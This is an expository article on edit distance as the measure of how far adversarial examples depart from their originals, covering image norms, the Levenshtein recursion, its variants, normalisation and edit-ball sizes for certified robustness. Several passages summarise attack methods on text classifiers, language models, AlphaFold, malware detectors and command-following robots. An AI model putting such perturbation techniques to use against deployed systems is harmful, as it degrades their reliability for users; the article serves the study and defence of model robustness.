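# Edit distance as a measure of how far an adversarial example departs from its original

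## What is edit distance, and why do adversarial examples need it?

Edit distance measures the difference between two sequences as the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, "heart" and "hearth" are one edit apart because adding one letter turns the first into the second. Spelling correctors and programs that compare DNA have long used edit distance. Machine-learning researchers use it to describe adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Such alterations are interesting only if they are small. An attacker who could rewrite all of a favourable film review could make it unfavourable, and a model that called it unfavourable would be right. Researchers therefore need to measure how far the altered input is from the original,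 and for text, program files and other sequences they often use edit distance.

### Images and norms

Much of the early work on adversarial examples dealt with image classifiers, and its definitions show what edit distance had to replace. A digital image is a vector x with one or more numbers for each pixel. The attacker adds a second vector δ of the same length to get the altered image x′ = x + δ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph of a panda. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that would increase the error. In symbols, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the model's error and ε is the step size. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an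 8-bit image, GoogLeNet labelled the panda a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture, calls the change "unnoticeable".

A norm measures the size of δ as a single number computed from all its entries. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the three common norms. The L0 norm counts the nonzero entries of δ, which for an image is roughly the number of pixels the attacker changed. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest absolute value of any entry. For δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), the L0, L2 and L∞ norms are 2, 5 and 4.

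The panda attack keeps the L∞ norm small, and Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change is enough. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. Adding δ changes the score by w · δ. If every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the score changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of entries. This change grows with n, while the L∞ norm stays at ε. If ε = 0.007, m = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the score changes by 70, although each entry changes by less than a hundredth. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

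None of the norms matches human sight exactly. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and leave the search for a better measure to later work. Researchers still use a norm as a proxy for visibility. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, describe the norm as the part of the definition that captures imperceptible change.

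### Why norms fail for sequences

Norms measure the distance between two inputs by subtracting one from the other, which cannot be done with symbols such as letters. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) started from the formula used for images and concluded that it cannot apply directly to text, because text consists of symbols. They overstated the problem when they added that nobody had defined a metric for the difference between two texts, since edit distance, which they went on to propose, was already more than fifty years old.

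Computer files present the same difficulty, even though a byte is a number from 0 to 255. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, gives an example in which the vector (−0.09, 0.07, 0.01, 0.1) is added to the four bytes 78, 74, 2D and 00 (in hexadecimal). The vector is small under any norm, but the result is not a sequence of bytes, because its entries are not whole numbers. Allowing only whole-number changes does not help much, because the numbering does not reflect similarity. In the usual character codes "a" is 97, "b" is 98 and "z" is 122, so replacing "a" with "z" would count as a change 25 times as large as replacing it with "b".

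L0 is the one norm that still works, because counting the positions at which two sequences differ takes no arithmetic on the symbols. For sequences, it is called the Hamming distance. It compares only sequences of equal length, so it can't measure attacks that change the length. It can also be large when a few edits shift many symbols. Moving the "h" in "heart" from the front to the end gives "earth", which differs from "heart" in all five positions. The Hamming distance is therefore 5, the maximum for a five-letter word, although the attacker made only two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Inserting one byte at the start of a long file likewise shifts every byte after it.

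### The recursion and a worked table

Edit distance avoids the trouble with shifts by looking for the cheapest way to line the two sequences up. Let x have m symbols and y have n, and write D(i, j) for the edit distance between the first i symbols of x and the first j symbols of y. Turning i symbols into nothing takes i deletions, and building j symbols from nothing takes j insertions, so

D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

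For all other cells,

D(i, j) = min { 1 + D(i−1, j), 1 + D(i, j−1), c + D(i−1, j−1) },

where c is 0 if the i-th symbol of x equals the j-th symbol of y, and 1 otherwise. The three terms cover everything that can happen at the end of the two pieces: the attacker deletes the last symbol of x, inserts the last symbol of y, or pairs the two symbols off, at no cost if they match and for one substitution if they do not. The distance between the whole sequences is D(m, n).

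Gao and colleagues illustrate their attack with the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart", changing "heart" to "herat". The rest of the sentence stays the same and adds nothing to the distance, so we only need to compare the last words. The table below has a row for each letter of "heart" and a column for each letter of "herat". The dashes mark the empty sequence.

| | – | h | e | r | a | t |
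|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **h** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **e** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **r** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **t** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

Each cell depends only on its neighbours above, to the left, and diagonally above to the left. For example, the cell in row "a" and column "r" compares "hea" with "her". The neighbour above gives 1 + 1, the one to the left gives 1 + 1, and the diagonal one gives 0 + 1, where the 1 is added because "a" and "r" differ. The cell takes the smallest of these totals, which is 1. The bottom right-hand cell holds the edit distance between "heart" and "herat", which is 2.

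Tracing the minima backwards from that cell recovers the edits. The cell for "hear" and "hera" can take its value of 2 from any of its three neighbours, so there are three shortest routes. The attacker can substitute both of the last two letters, delete the "a" and insert it again after the "r", or insert an "r" before the "a" and delete the original "r". A typist would call this swap of neighbouring letters a single slip, and some variants of edit distance count it as a single edit.

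Filling the table takes time proportional to m × n. This is fast for words but slow for large files, because two programs of a million bytes each need a trillion cells. Checking only whether the distance is at most k can be faster. D(i, j) is always at least the difference between i and j, so only cells within k steps of the diagonal matter.

### What makes it a distance

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that edit distance, unlike a norm, applies directly to text and still satisfies all the axioms of a metric, the mathematical term for a well-behaved distance. Writing d(x, y) for the edit distance, they are:

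- d(x, y) ≥ 0 (non-negativity);
- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y (identity);
- d(x, y) = d(y, x) (symmetry);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) (the triangle inequality).

Symmetry holds because any edit can be undone with one edit. An insertion undoes a deletion and vice versa, and one substitution undoes another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that symmetry fails if the attacker may only delete or may only insert. For example, one deletion turns "hearth" into "heart", but turning it back requires an insertion. The triangle inequality holds because the edits from x to y, followed by those from y to z, are one way of getting from x to z, though perhaps not the shortest. An attacker who makes three edits and then two more is therefore at most five edits from the original.

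### The edit ball and the two problems built on it

All the sequences within k edits of an original x form its edit ball of radius k:

B_k(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k }.

The ball of radius 2 around "heart" contains "heart" itself, "hearth", "hear", "herat", "earth" and thousands of strings that are not words. The ball grows so quickly with its radius k that nobody can list all its members for long inputs. The radius is the attacker's edit budget and plays the same role as ε does for images.

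Given a model f, an input x that f classifies correctly and a budget k, an attacker tries to find a sequence in B_k(x) that f gets wrong. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) states the problem this way, counting edits in tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads as single symbols), but its attacker seeks the sequence in B_k(x) with the worst prediction rather than just any error. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) instead present the task as a minimisation problem, which is to find the input nearest to x that changes the model's answer. If k* is the distance from x to that input, a search with budget k can succeed only when k is at least k*.

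The defender wants to show that the ball contains no such input, that is, that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B_r(x).

A proof of this statement is a certificate, and the largest r for which the defender can prove it is the certified radius. One successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is robust, since a better attack may succeed. Defensive distillation, a method of retraining image classifiers, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded against it on every image they tried.

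A successful attack gives an upper bound on k*, the smallest number of edits that can make the model fail on a given input, and a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with five edits, k* is at most 5. If a certificate covers radius 2, meaning all changes of up to two edits, k* is at least 3. Given both results for the same input, k* could be 3, 4 or 5.

An adversarial example must keep the original's correct label, but the edit-distance ball contains every sequence within the allowed number of edits, regardless of meaning. For example, "The film is now worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" are one substitution apart. A model that labels them differently has made no error, and a certificate that covers both would guarantee a wrong label for one of them. A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same across the ball, so if the model mislabels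 the original, it gives the same label to every other sequence in the ball.

### Which inputs, and where the idea came from

The same definitions apply to any input that is a string of symbols, though text is the most familiar case. The RS-Del paper treats executable programs as sequences of bytes and also mentions attacks on source code and PDF files. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, attacked models that read bank transactions, electronic health records and text. They kept the altered sequences near the originals with a second neural network that estimates edit distance, because a gradient-based attack needs a smooth quantity and edit distance changes in whole steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) counts each inserted, deleted or replaced transaction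 as 1 and treats an attack as perfect if one such change alters the model's output. Kuleshov and colleagues classified stretches of DNA and measured closeness differently, replacing letters only where the gene would still encode the same protein.

Edit distance comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Richard Hamming had studied messages in which noise replaces some symbols with others, and his distance counts the replacements. Vladimir Levenshtein extended the theory to channels that also lose symbols or add spurious ones, in a 1965 paper that appeared in English in 1966 (Berger, Waterman and Yu, 2020, *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search*). The distance now bears Levenshtein's name, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists "edit distance" as another name for it. A receiver can correct any k errors if the balls of radius k around the permitted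 messages do not overlap, because every garbled message is then within k errors of only one permitted message. The defender of a classifier similarly wants one answer for the whole ball around an input, but has to get it from a trained model that nobody designed for that purpose.

By 2018, researchers were using edit distance for adversarial text, with an edit budget meant to keep changes unnoticeable, as it was for images. Gao and colleagues kept the number of edits low so that the new words would be "imperceptibly different" from the old ones. Belinkov and Glass wrote in the same year that people may notice even small changes to a text. An attacker can change an image by altering a hundred thousand values very slightly, but the smallest edit to a text changes a whole letter. The count also doesn't depend on which letters change. Both "herat" and "earth" are two edits from "heart", but a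 reader might take the first for a typo and the second for a different word. Treating an edit budget as a limit on what an attacker can get away with therefore assumes that a few edits will go unnoticed, which the definition of edit distance does not guarantee.

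## Which distance should be used, and over which units?

Plain edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, puts "herat" and "earth" equally far from "heart". Other measures give the two different distances because they allow different edits, weight them differently or count units larger than a letter. The choice of measure defines what the attacker can do, since a distance limit of two allows a different set of altered inputs under each measure. A result that holds for one set may fail for another.

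### Permitting other edits

Navarro's survey, *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, gives a general definition that covers most of the alternatives. Each distance has a set of permitted operations, and each operation replaces one short string with another and has a weight. The distance from x to y is the lowest total weight of operations that turn x into y, or infinity if the operations cannot do it. Levenshtein distance permits three operations, each with a weight of 1, and the most similar distances permit fewer or more.

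Hamming distance permits only substitutions, which is why it is infinite between strings of different lengths.

Longest-common-subsequence distance permits only insertions and deletions. A common subsequence is a string that can be produced from either x or y by deletions alone. To turn x into y, the attacker deletes every letter of x outside the longest common subsequence and inserts every letter of y outside it. If x has m letters, y has n and the longest common subsequence has L, the distance is m + n − 2L. "Heart" and "heard" share "hear", so their distance is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. A substitution counts as two edits because the attacker has to delete one letter and insert another.

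Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds a fourth operation, the swap of two neighbouring letters, which counts as one edit. It suits typing errors. Navarro cites a 1964 finding by Frederick Damerau that one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap is enough to correct 80% of misspellings.

| | heart / herat | heart / xhear | heart / heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Levenshtein | 2 | 2 | 1 |
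| Longest common subsequence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Damerau–Levenshtein | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Levenshtein over whole words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second column shows the largest gap, because the "x" in front shifts every letter that remains.

Two versions of the swap distance are in use. The simpler one adds a term to the recursion for Levenshtein distance. If the last two letters of one string are the last two of the other in reverse, the cell may also take the value D(i−2, j−2) + 1. This version never edits a swapped pair again, so it gives a distance of 3 between "to" and "opt", although swapping the letters to get "ot" and then inserting "p" takes only two steps. According to the documentation of textmetrics, a software library for comparing strings, most programs that claim to compute Damerau's distance compute this restricted version. It breaks the triangle inequality, since "to" is 1 from "ot" and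 "ot" is 1 from "opt", but "to" is 3 from "opt". This example contradicts Navarro's statement that distances built by the recipe always satisfy the inequality, because the recipe also forbids editing the same stretch twice.

Edit distance is not symmetric when the attacker may only insert or only delete, because no permitted edit can undo another. If only insertions are allowed, the distance from x to y is the difference in length when y contains all of x's letters in order, and infinite otherwise. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues therefore write the distance with an arrow from the original to the altered input, and label the edit ball with the permitted edits. The asymmetry does not invalidate their proofs, because an attacker always starts from the original.

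### Pricing edits differently

In a weighted edit distance the cost depends on the symbols involved. Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, used weights to attack AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. There are 20 common amino acids, each with its own letter. Biologists have long compared proteins with a table called BLOSUM62, which scores each pair of amino acids by how often one replaces the other in stretches that evolution has otherwise preserved. Writing B for the table, s for the original and s′ for the altered sequence, the distance is

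D(s, s′) = Σᵢ [ B(sᵢ, sᵢ) − B(sᵢ, s′ᵢ) ].

An unchanged position adds nothing. Replacing valine with the similar isoleucine adds 4 − 3 = 1, and replacing tryptophan with lysine adds 11 − (−3) = 14. Alkhouri and colleagues show two altered versions of one protein. Each differs from the original in four positions, but their weighted distances from it are 12 and 42. The formula covers only substitutions, so it is a weighted Hamming distance. It is asymmetric, because replacing lysine with tryptophan adds only 8.

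The attack allowed a weighted distance of 20 and at most five substitutions. Within those limits, the predicted shape moved by 1 to 49.5 ångströms, depending on the protein, whereas natural proteins that share half their sequence usually match to within about 1 ångström. The weights are meant to restrict the attacker to changes that preserve the true shape, which a plain count cannot do, but they succeed only on average. Alkhouri and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with one another rather than with measured shapes of the altered proteins, and they acknowledge that a few small changes do refold a protein. In such a case, AlphaFold's prediction would be correct and the attack would still count as a success.

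### Characters, words and bytes

The same change can be large or small depending on the unit. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on text classifiers and gives several ways to alter the word "awfully". Replacing it with "terribly" is one word edit but six character edits. Replacing an "l" with the digit 1, to make "awfu1ly", is one edit in either unit.

Counting in words can also give the larger number. In another of their examples, Li and colleagues changed a film review by writing "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k", and Amazon's sentiment classifier went from 100% negative to 89% positive. The attack took three character edits but four word edits, because splitting "weak" into two words counts as a substitution and an insertion. One character edit can cause at most two word edits, by splitting a word or joining two, so a character budget also limits the number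 of word edits. A word budget doesn't limit the number of character edits, because a new word can be any length.

Speech recognition uses the word error rate, which is the word-level edit distance between a transcript and the correct text, divided by the number of words in the correct text. For "this film has a special place in my herat", where the last word should be "heart", the rate is 1/9, or 11%. At the character level, the same change is two edits in 41 characters, or 5%. The word error rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

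Edits can also be counted in bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text, the Latin letter "o" takes one byte and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter takes two, so replacing one with the other is one character edit but two byte edits. Language models process text as tokens, and a single character edit can change several tokens.

### Dividing by length

Two edits turn "as" into "on", which leaves nothing of the original, but two edits also turn "ornithological" into "onitological", which most readers would still recognise. De la Higuera and Micó (2008), in *A Contextual Normalised Edit Distance*, use pairs like these to argue that an edit count should take length into account. The simplest ways are to divide the count by the sum of the two lengths, the longer length or the shorter one. Dividing by the longer length gives 1 for the first pair and 0.14 for the second.

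All three divisions break the triangle inequality. "Heart" is one edit from "hearth", "hearth" is one edit from "earth", and "heart" is two edits from "earth". The detour passes through a longer word, so its steps have larger denominators than the direct route:

| Divide by | heart → hearth | hearth → earth | Total by detour | heart → earth directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of lengths | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.18 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
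| Longer length | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Length of the edit path | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Dividing by the shorter length passes this test but violates the triangle inequality on "hear", "heart" and "hearth". The distance from "hear" to "heart" is 1/4 and from "heart" to "hearth" is 1/5, which add up to less than the distance of 2/4 from "hear" to "hearth".

The last row of the table uses a definition that Marzal and Vidal proposed in 1993. An edit path lists the steps that turn one string into another, including the letters that are kept. A path's score is its number of edits divided by its number of steps, and the distance is the lowest score of any path. From "heart" to "earth", the path deletes "h", keeps four letters and inserts "h", which makes two edits in six steps. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) proved that this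 distance satisfies the triangle inequality when all edits have equal weight, which had been an open question for almost thirty years.

The triangle inequality can fail again when edits have unequal weights. Fisman and Tzarfati (2024), in *When Is the Normalized Edit Distance over Non-Uniform Weights a Metric?*, consider strings of the letters "a" and "b" in which inserting or deleting an "a" has weight 0.1 and every other edit has weight 1. The direct path from "a" to "b" with the lowest average weight deletes one letter and inserts the other, for an average of (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. A detour through "baaaa" averages 0.28 from "a" to "baaaa" and 0.08 from "baaaa" to "b", a total of 0.36. The extra "a"s lower the averages because inserting or deleting each one adds a step to the path but only 0.1 to its total weight. Fisman and Tzarfati prove exactly which weights preserve the inequality. The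 main requirement is that every insertion or deletion has a weight of at least half the largest distance possible between any two strings.

Some uses do not need the triangle inequality. When de la Higuera and Micó classified handwritten digits by comparing strings that describe their outlines, plain edit distance gave an error rate of 6.19% and Marzal and Vidal's distance gave 5.04%. Dividing edit distance by the longer string's length gave the lowest rate, 4.85%, even though the result is not a metric. For adversarial examples, the inequality matters when an attacker works in stages. If edit distance is divided by the longer length, two stages of 0.17 each can produce an example at a distance of 0.40 from the original.

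A tester can avoid all of this by dividing by the length of the original alone. That length is fixed before the attack begins, so a 10% budget for an original of n characters is an ordinary edit ball of radius 0.1n. TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language models, scores altered sentences by Levenshtein distance divided by sentence length, though its documentation does not specify whether that is the length of the original or the altered sentence. A proportional budget still allows an attacker to concentrate the edits in one place. Ten per cent of a 1,200-character review is 120 edits, enough to rewrite the sentence that contains the verdict.

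### Overlap and meaning

TextBugger illustrates how researchers combine edit distance with other measures. Li and colleagues report four for each altered text:

- the Levenshtein distance in characters;
- the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of words, meaning the number of words the texts share divided by the number that occur in either;
- the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between vectors that represent the texts;
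- the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, from a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder, which they call semantic similarity.

For the sentence that ends in "herat", the two texts share eight words out of ten, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.8. The measure ignores word order and repetition, so "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1, although they are two word edits apart and describe different events.

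TextBugger uses four measures of how far a text has changed, but only semantic similarity, measured by cosine, restricts the attack. It rejects any text whose semantic similarity to the original is 0.8 or below. Li and colleagues calculate edit distance, Jaccard similarity and Euclidean distance afterwards, explaining that these reflect the size of a change but cannot guarantee that the meaning survives. Although TextBugger sets no limit on edit distance, it still produces texts at small edit distances. On film reviews that averaged 216 words, almost 80% of the altered texts were within 25 character edits of the original for two of the three models attacked, and almost 90% had a semantic similarity of at least 0.9.

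Distances between vectors can also miss differences in meaning. Li and colleagues noticed that one common set of word vectors places "better" next to "worst", because the two words appear in similar contexts. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) found in *Elephant in the Room* that a sentence encoder only weakly separates good alterations from bad ones. They ran several attacks on a classifier of restaurant reviews and scored the results for semantic similarity, with the same encoder as TextBugger, and for word overlap, with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. HotFlip, which replaced single words, scored 92.6 out of 100 for overlap and 66.5 for similarity. DeepFool, an attack first designed for images, scored only 20.1 for overlap but 61.7 for similarity, even though Xu and colleagues describe its output as incoherent. An edit count would have separated the two attacks easily. Xu and colleagues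 conclude that a good adversarial text must also read naturally and keep its correct label, and that only people can judge the label.

### Normalising before counting

Unicode, the standard that assigns numeric codes to characters, often has more than one way to encode what a reader would consider the same character. For example, "é" can be a single code or an "e" followed by an accent. Comparing codes would give two edits between these forms, so a tester has to decide whether to convert them to a common form before counting. The textmetrics library does this conversion and counts whole visible characters rather than codes.

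In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they counted edits. They attacked robots that follow written commands, altering a command such as "put the bowl on the stove" so that the robot put the bowl somewhere else. Before counting, they applied NFKC, a conversion that merges different codes for the same character and variants such as full-width letters, and they turned every kind of blank into an ordinary space. They kept capitals and repeated spaces, so changing a letter's case or adding an extra space counts as an edit. NFKC does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, so replacing the "o" in "stove" with a Cyrillic "o" also counts as one edit, even if nobody can see the difference. They allowed at most 12 character edits.

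Any conversion of the text before measurement gives some changes a distance of zero. If a model receives the raw text but the tester measures the converted text, an attacker can replace ordinary letters with full-width ones without increasing the measured distance, and may still change the model's answer. It is safest to merge only the forms that the model itself merges before processing the text. For example, Li and colleagues found that changing "no" to "No" affected a classifier's prediction, but a measure that ignored case would have counted that edit as no change.

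Puthumanaillam and colleagues set an edit budget, but they also checked that an altered command is readable, does not mention the attacker's goal and still expresses the original task. Their examples show that the edit count alone does not determine whether the task is preserved. "Put the bowl on the plate" is four edits from the original command, well within the budget, but it is a different command. "Put the bowl on the stove carefully" takes ten edits and leaves the task the same. A longer command that describes the bowl as small and ceramic and the stove as hot and black also preserves the task, but exceeds the budget. In practice, the budget hardly constrained the attacks, since successful ones typically used between 2.4 and 5.4 edits, depending on the model.

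### Series of numbers

Heart traces, prices and sensor readings are sequences of numbers, so norms apply to them, but norms handle shifts poorly, as Hamming distance does. The series (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0) contain the same spike one step apart, yet their Euclidean distance is about 7.1, as though the two spikes were unrelated.

Dynamic time warping lines the series up first. Its recursion resembles the one for edit distance:

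C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min { C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) },

where d(xᵢ, zⱼ) is the difference between two values. It has no fixed charge for an insertion or a deletion. Instead, one value may pair with several neighbours in the other series, and each pairing costs the difference between the values. The two series above are at distance 0, because the first zero of one pairs with two zeros of the other, the spikes pair up, and the last zero pairs with the remaining two. Two different series can therefore be at distance 0, which no metric allows. The triangle inequality fails as well: (0) is at distance 1 from (0, 1), which is at distance 1 from (1, 1, 1), but (0) and (1, 1, 1) are 3 apart. A variant known as ERP, which does charge for gaps, is a metric.

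Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that attacks on time series should measure distance by dynamic time warping because a Euclidean bound admits series that really belong to another class. They support this with plots of one dataset in which the classes separate more cleanly under warping. They also prove that, for the same bound, warping allows every series that Euclidean distance allows, and more, since pairing values position by position is one of the possible alignments. This theorem weakens their argument, because any wrong-class series that the Euclidean bound admits is also admitted under warping unless the bound is tightened.

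Warping distance can also be used solely for measurement. *TSFool* (2022) compares a new attack on heartbeat recordings with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps. The average warping distance from the original was 0.64 for the new attack and 1.17 for the standard one.

### Matching the measure to the attacker

The distance should allow the same edits the attacker can make. Hamming distance fits an attacker who overwrites symbols in place, such as one who mutates single amino acids or replaces words one for one with synonyms. Damerau–Levenshtein distance over characters fits an attacker whose changes should pass for typos. Insertion-only distance fits an attacker who can add bytes to a program but would break it by removing any. A warping distance is the natural choice for signals that may speed up or slow down.

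When nobody knows which edits the attacker will use, Levenshtein distance over characters is a sensible default, because a certificate for it also covers several other kinds of change. Every substitution is one edit, so a certificate of radius 4 covers any four substitutions. A swap takes at most two edits, so the same certificate covers any two swaps. A Hamming certificate of radius 4 doesn't cover a text with even one extra letter. For attacks, the implication is reversed, so four substitutions that fool a model disprove a claim of robustness to four edits, but an attack that needs an insertion doesn't disprove a claim about substitutions.

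The default works less well against an attacker who replaces whole words. A certificate in characters would need a radius of six to cover the change from "awfully" to "terribly", and would then have to cover every other change of up to six edits, including "stove" to "plate". If distance is counted in words, a radius of one covers the replacement, but it also allows any other word in that position, including one with the opposite meaning. Defenders against such attacks therefore often combine word-level Hamming distance with a list of permitted synonyms for each word.

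## How many sequences lie within a given edit distance?

Exactly 281 strings of lower-case letters lie within one edit of "hello", counting "hello" itself. Such a set is called an edit ball, and its size determines whether a defender can test every altered input or needs a proof that covers them all. Researchers also use this size to compare certificates based on different distances.

### One edit from "hello"

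A substitution can replace any of the five letters with any of 25 others, which gives 125 strings. These and the original are the 126 members of the Hamming ball of radius 1. The other 155 strings have a different length.

Deleting one letter from "hello" can be done in five ways but produces only four strings, because deleting either "l" leaves "helo". In general, the number of strings one deletion away equals the number of runs, or unbroken blocks of the same symbol. "Hello" has four runs, "world" has five and "aaaaa" has one. A block of a thousand zero bytes in a program file is a single run, so deleting any one of them gives the same file.

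Insertions also produce duplicates. There are six places to insert a letter and 26 letters, which makes 156 combinations, but putting an "e" before the existing "e" gives the same string as putting it after. Each of the five letters causes one such duplicate, which leaves 151 strings. Repeated letters don't change this total. For "aaaaa", the six places and 25 other letters give 150 strings, and inserting another "a" anywhere gives one more, for a total of 151.

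The same independence holds for any number of insertions. Suppose an attacker inserts k symbols into a sequence of n symbols, from an alphabet of q. Read the longer sequence from left to right and tick off the symbols of the original in order, each as soon as it appears. A symbol that is the next one awaited is a hit, and any of the q − 1 others is a miss. Once the whole original has been ticked off, pick any one symbol and go on counting it as the hit. The longer sequence contains the original exactly when at most k of its n + k symbols are misses, so the number of such sequences is

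Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n + k, i) (q − 1)ⁱ,

where C(n + k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i positions are misses. The formula contains the length of the original but not its symbols. For "hello" and one insertion it gives 1 + 6 × 25 = 151.

### Two edits and more

With two edits, the ball around "hello" grows from 281 strings to 35,334.

| Length of string | Within one edit | Within two edits |
|---|---|---|
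| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 324 |
| 5 | 126 | 6,551 |
| 6 | 151 | 15,151 |
| 7 | 0 | 13,301 |
| **Total** | **281** | **35,334** |

The Hamming ball of radius 2 has only 6,376 members. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proves that the edit distance between two sequences of equal length never exceeds their Hamming distance, so all of these members are also in the edit ball. The other 175 five-letter strings in the edit ball, such as "ellos", need a deletion and an insertion.

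The formula above gives the bottom row of the table, but no comparably simple formula gives the rows in between. Different pairs of edits can produce the same string, and how often they do depends on the pattern of letters in the original. Coding theorists have worked on a closely related problem for decades. *On the size distribution of Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) describes even counting the words formed by both deleting and inserting symbols as unsolved. It reports an explicit expression for one deletion plus one insertion, and only upper bounds beyond that. Definitions vary between papers and are worth checking. For example, *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) uses "Levenshtein distance" for insertions and deletions alone and "edit distance" for the version that includes substitutions.

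Bounds are easier to get. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, the paper that introduced an attack named Charmer, write the sentence with an empty slot before, between and after its letters. "Hello" then has 11 positions, five letters and six slots. Every single edit amounts to choosing a position and putting one of the 26 letters, or nothing, into it. That makes 11 × 27 = 297 choices, 16 more than the true count: ten extra ways of changing nothing, five duplicate insertions and one duplicate deletion. For k edits, their bounds on the size of the ball are

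(qᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(q − 1) ≤ |B_k(x)| ≤ [(q + 1)(2(n + k) − 1)]ᵏ.

For "hello", the lower and upper bounds are 27 and 297 at one edit, and 703 and 123,201 at two. The lower bound does not depend on n, so it is very loose for long texts.

An exact count must include each string only once, however many sequences of edits produce it. A Levenshtein automaton does this by reading a candidate string one symbol at a time and keeping only the current row of the edit distance table against the original, with every value above k treated as k + 1. The string is within k edits of the original if the last entry of the final row is at most k. Since only the current row affects what follows, strings that produce the same row can be counted together. With "hello" and a budget of one edit, the 26 possible first letters produce just three rows, one for "h", one for "e" and one for the other 24 letters. The count tracks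 how many strings lead to each row, without listing the strings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who needed only the bounds, cite three algorithms of this general kind from between 2004 and 2016.

### Where exhaustive checking ends

Real inputs are longer than "hello" and use more symbols. In SST-2, a standard test set of film-review sentences for sentiment classifiers, the largest ball of radius 1 around a sentence contains 33,742 neighbours. In AG-News, a collection of short news items, the largest contains 85,686. A classifier that handles a thousand texts a second would check these in 34 and 86 seconds. A tester can therefore determine one-edit robustness exactly by trying every neighbour.

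Allowing a second edit makes this impractical. In a long text, most pairs of edits fall in different places and can be made in either order, so the number of sequences in the ball of radius 2 is roughly half the square of the number in the ball of radius 1. For "hello", this estimate gives 39,480, a little above the true 35,334. The largest SST-2 ball of radius 2 would contain about 570 million sentences, and checking them all for a single input would take the same classifier almost a week. Checking every sentence within three edits would take about two centuries. With a small alphabet, the problem arises somewhat later. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has about 680 sequences within one edit and a few hundred thousand within two, which is still manageable.

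Program files have too many neighbors to check one by one, however fast the computer. Huang and colleagues certify malware detectors against 128 byte edits and estimate that checking every file at that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries to the model. That is about 256¹²⁸, the number of ways to fill 128 bytes, and it leaves out the choice of where the bytes go. For a 10 KB file (n = 10,240, q = 256), the insertion formula gives more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files that are exactly 128 bytes longer and contain the original. A defender therefore has to reason about the whole ball without checking each file in it, and an attacker has to search it selectively, as Charmer does by choosing one edit at a time.

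### The cost of measuring one distance

Finding the distance between two given sequences takes much less work than searching a ball. For two programs of a million bytes each, the full table has a trillion cells, but keeping only those within k = 128 steps of the diagonal leaves at most 257 million.

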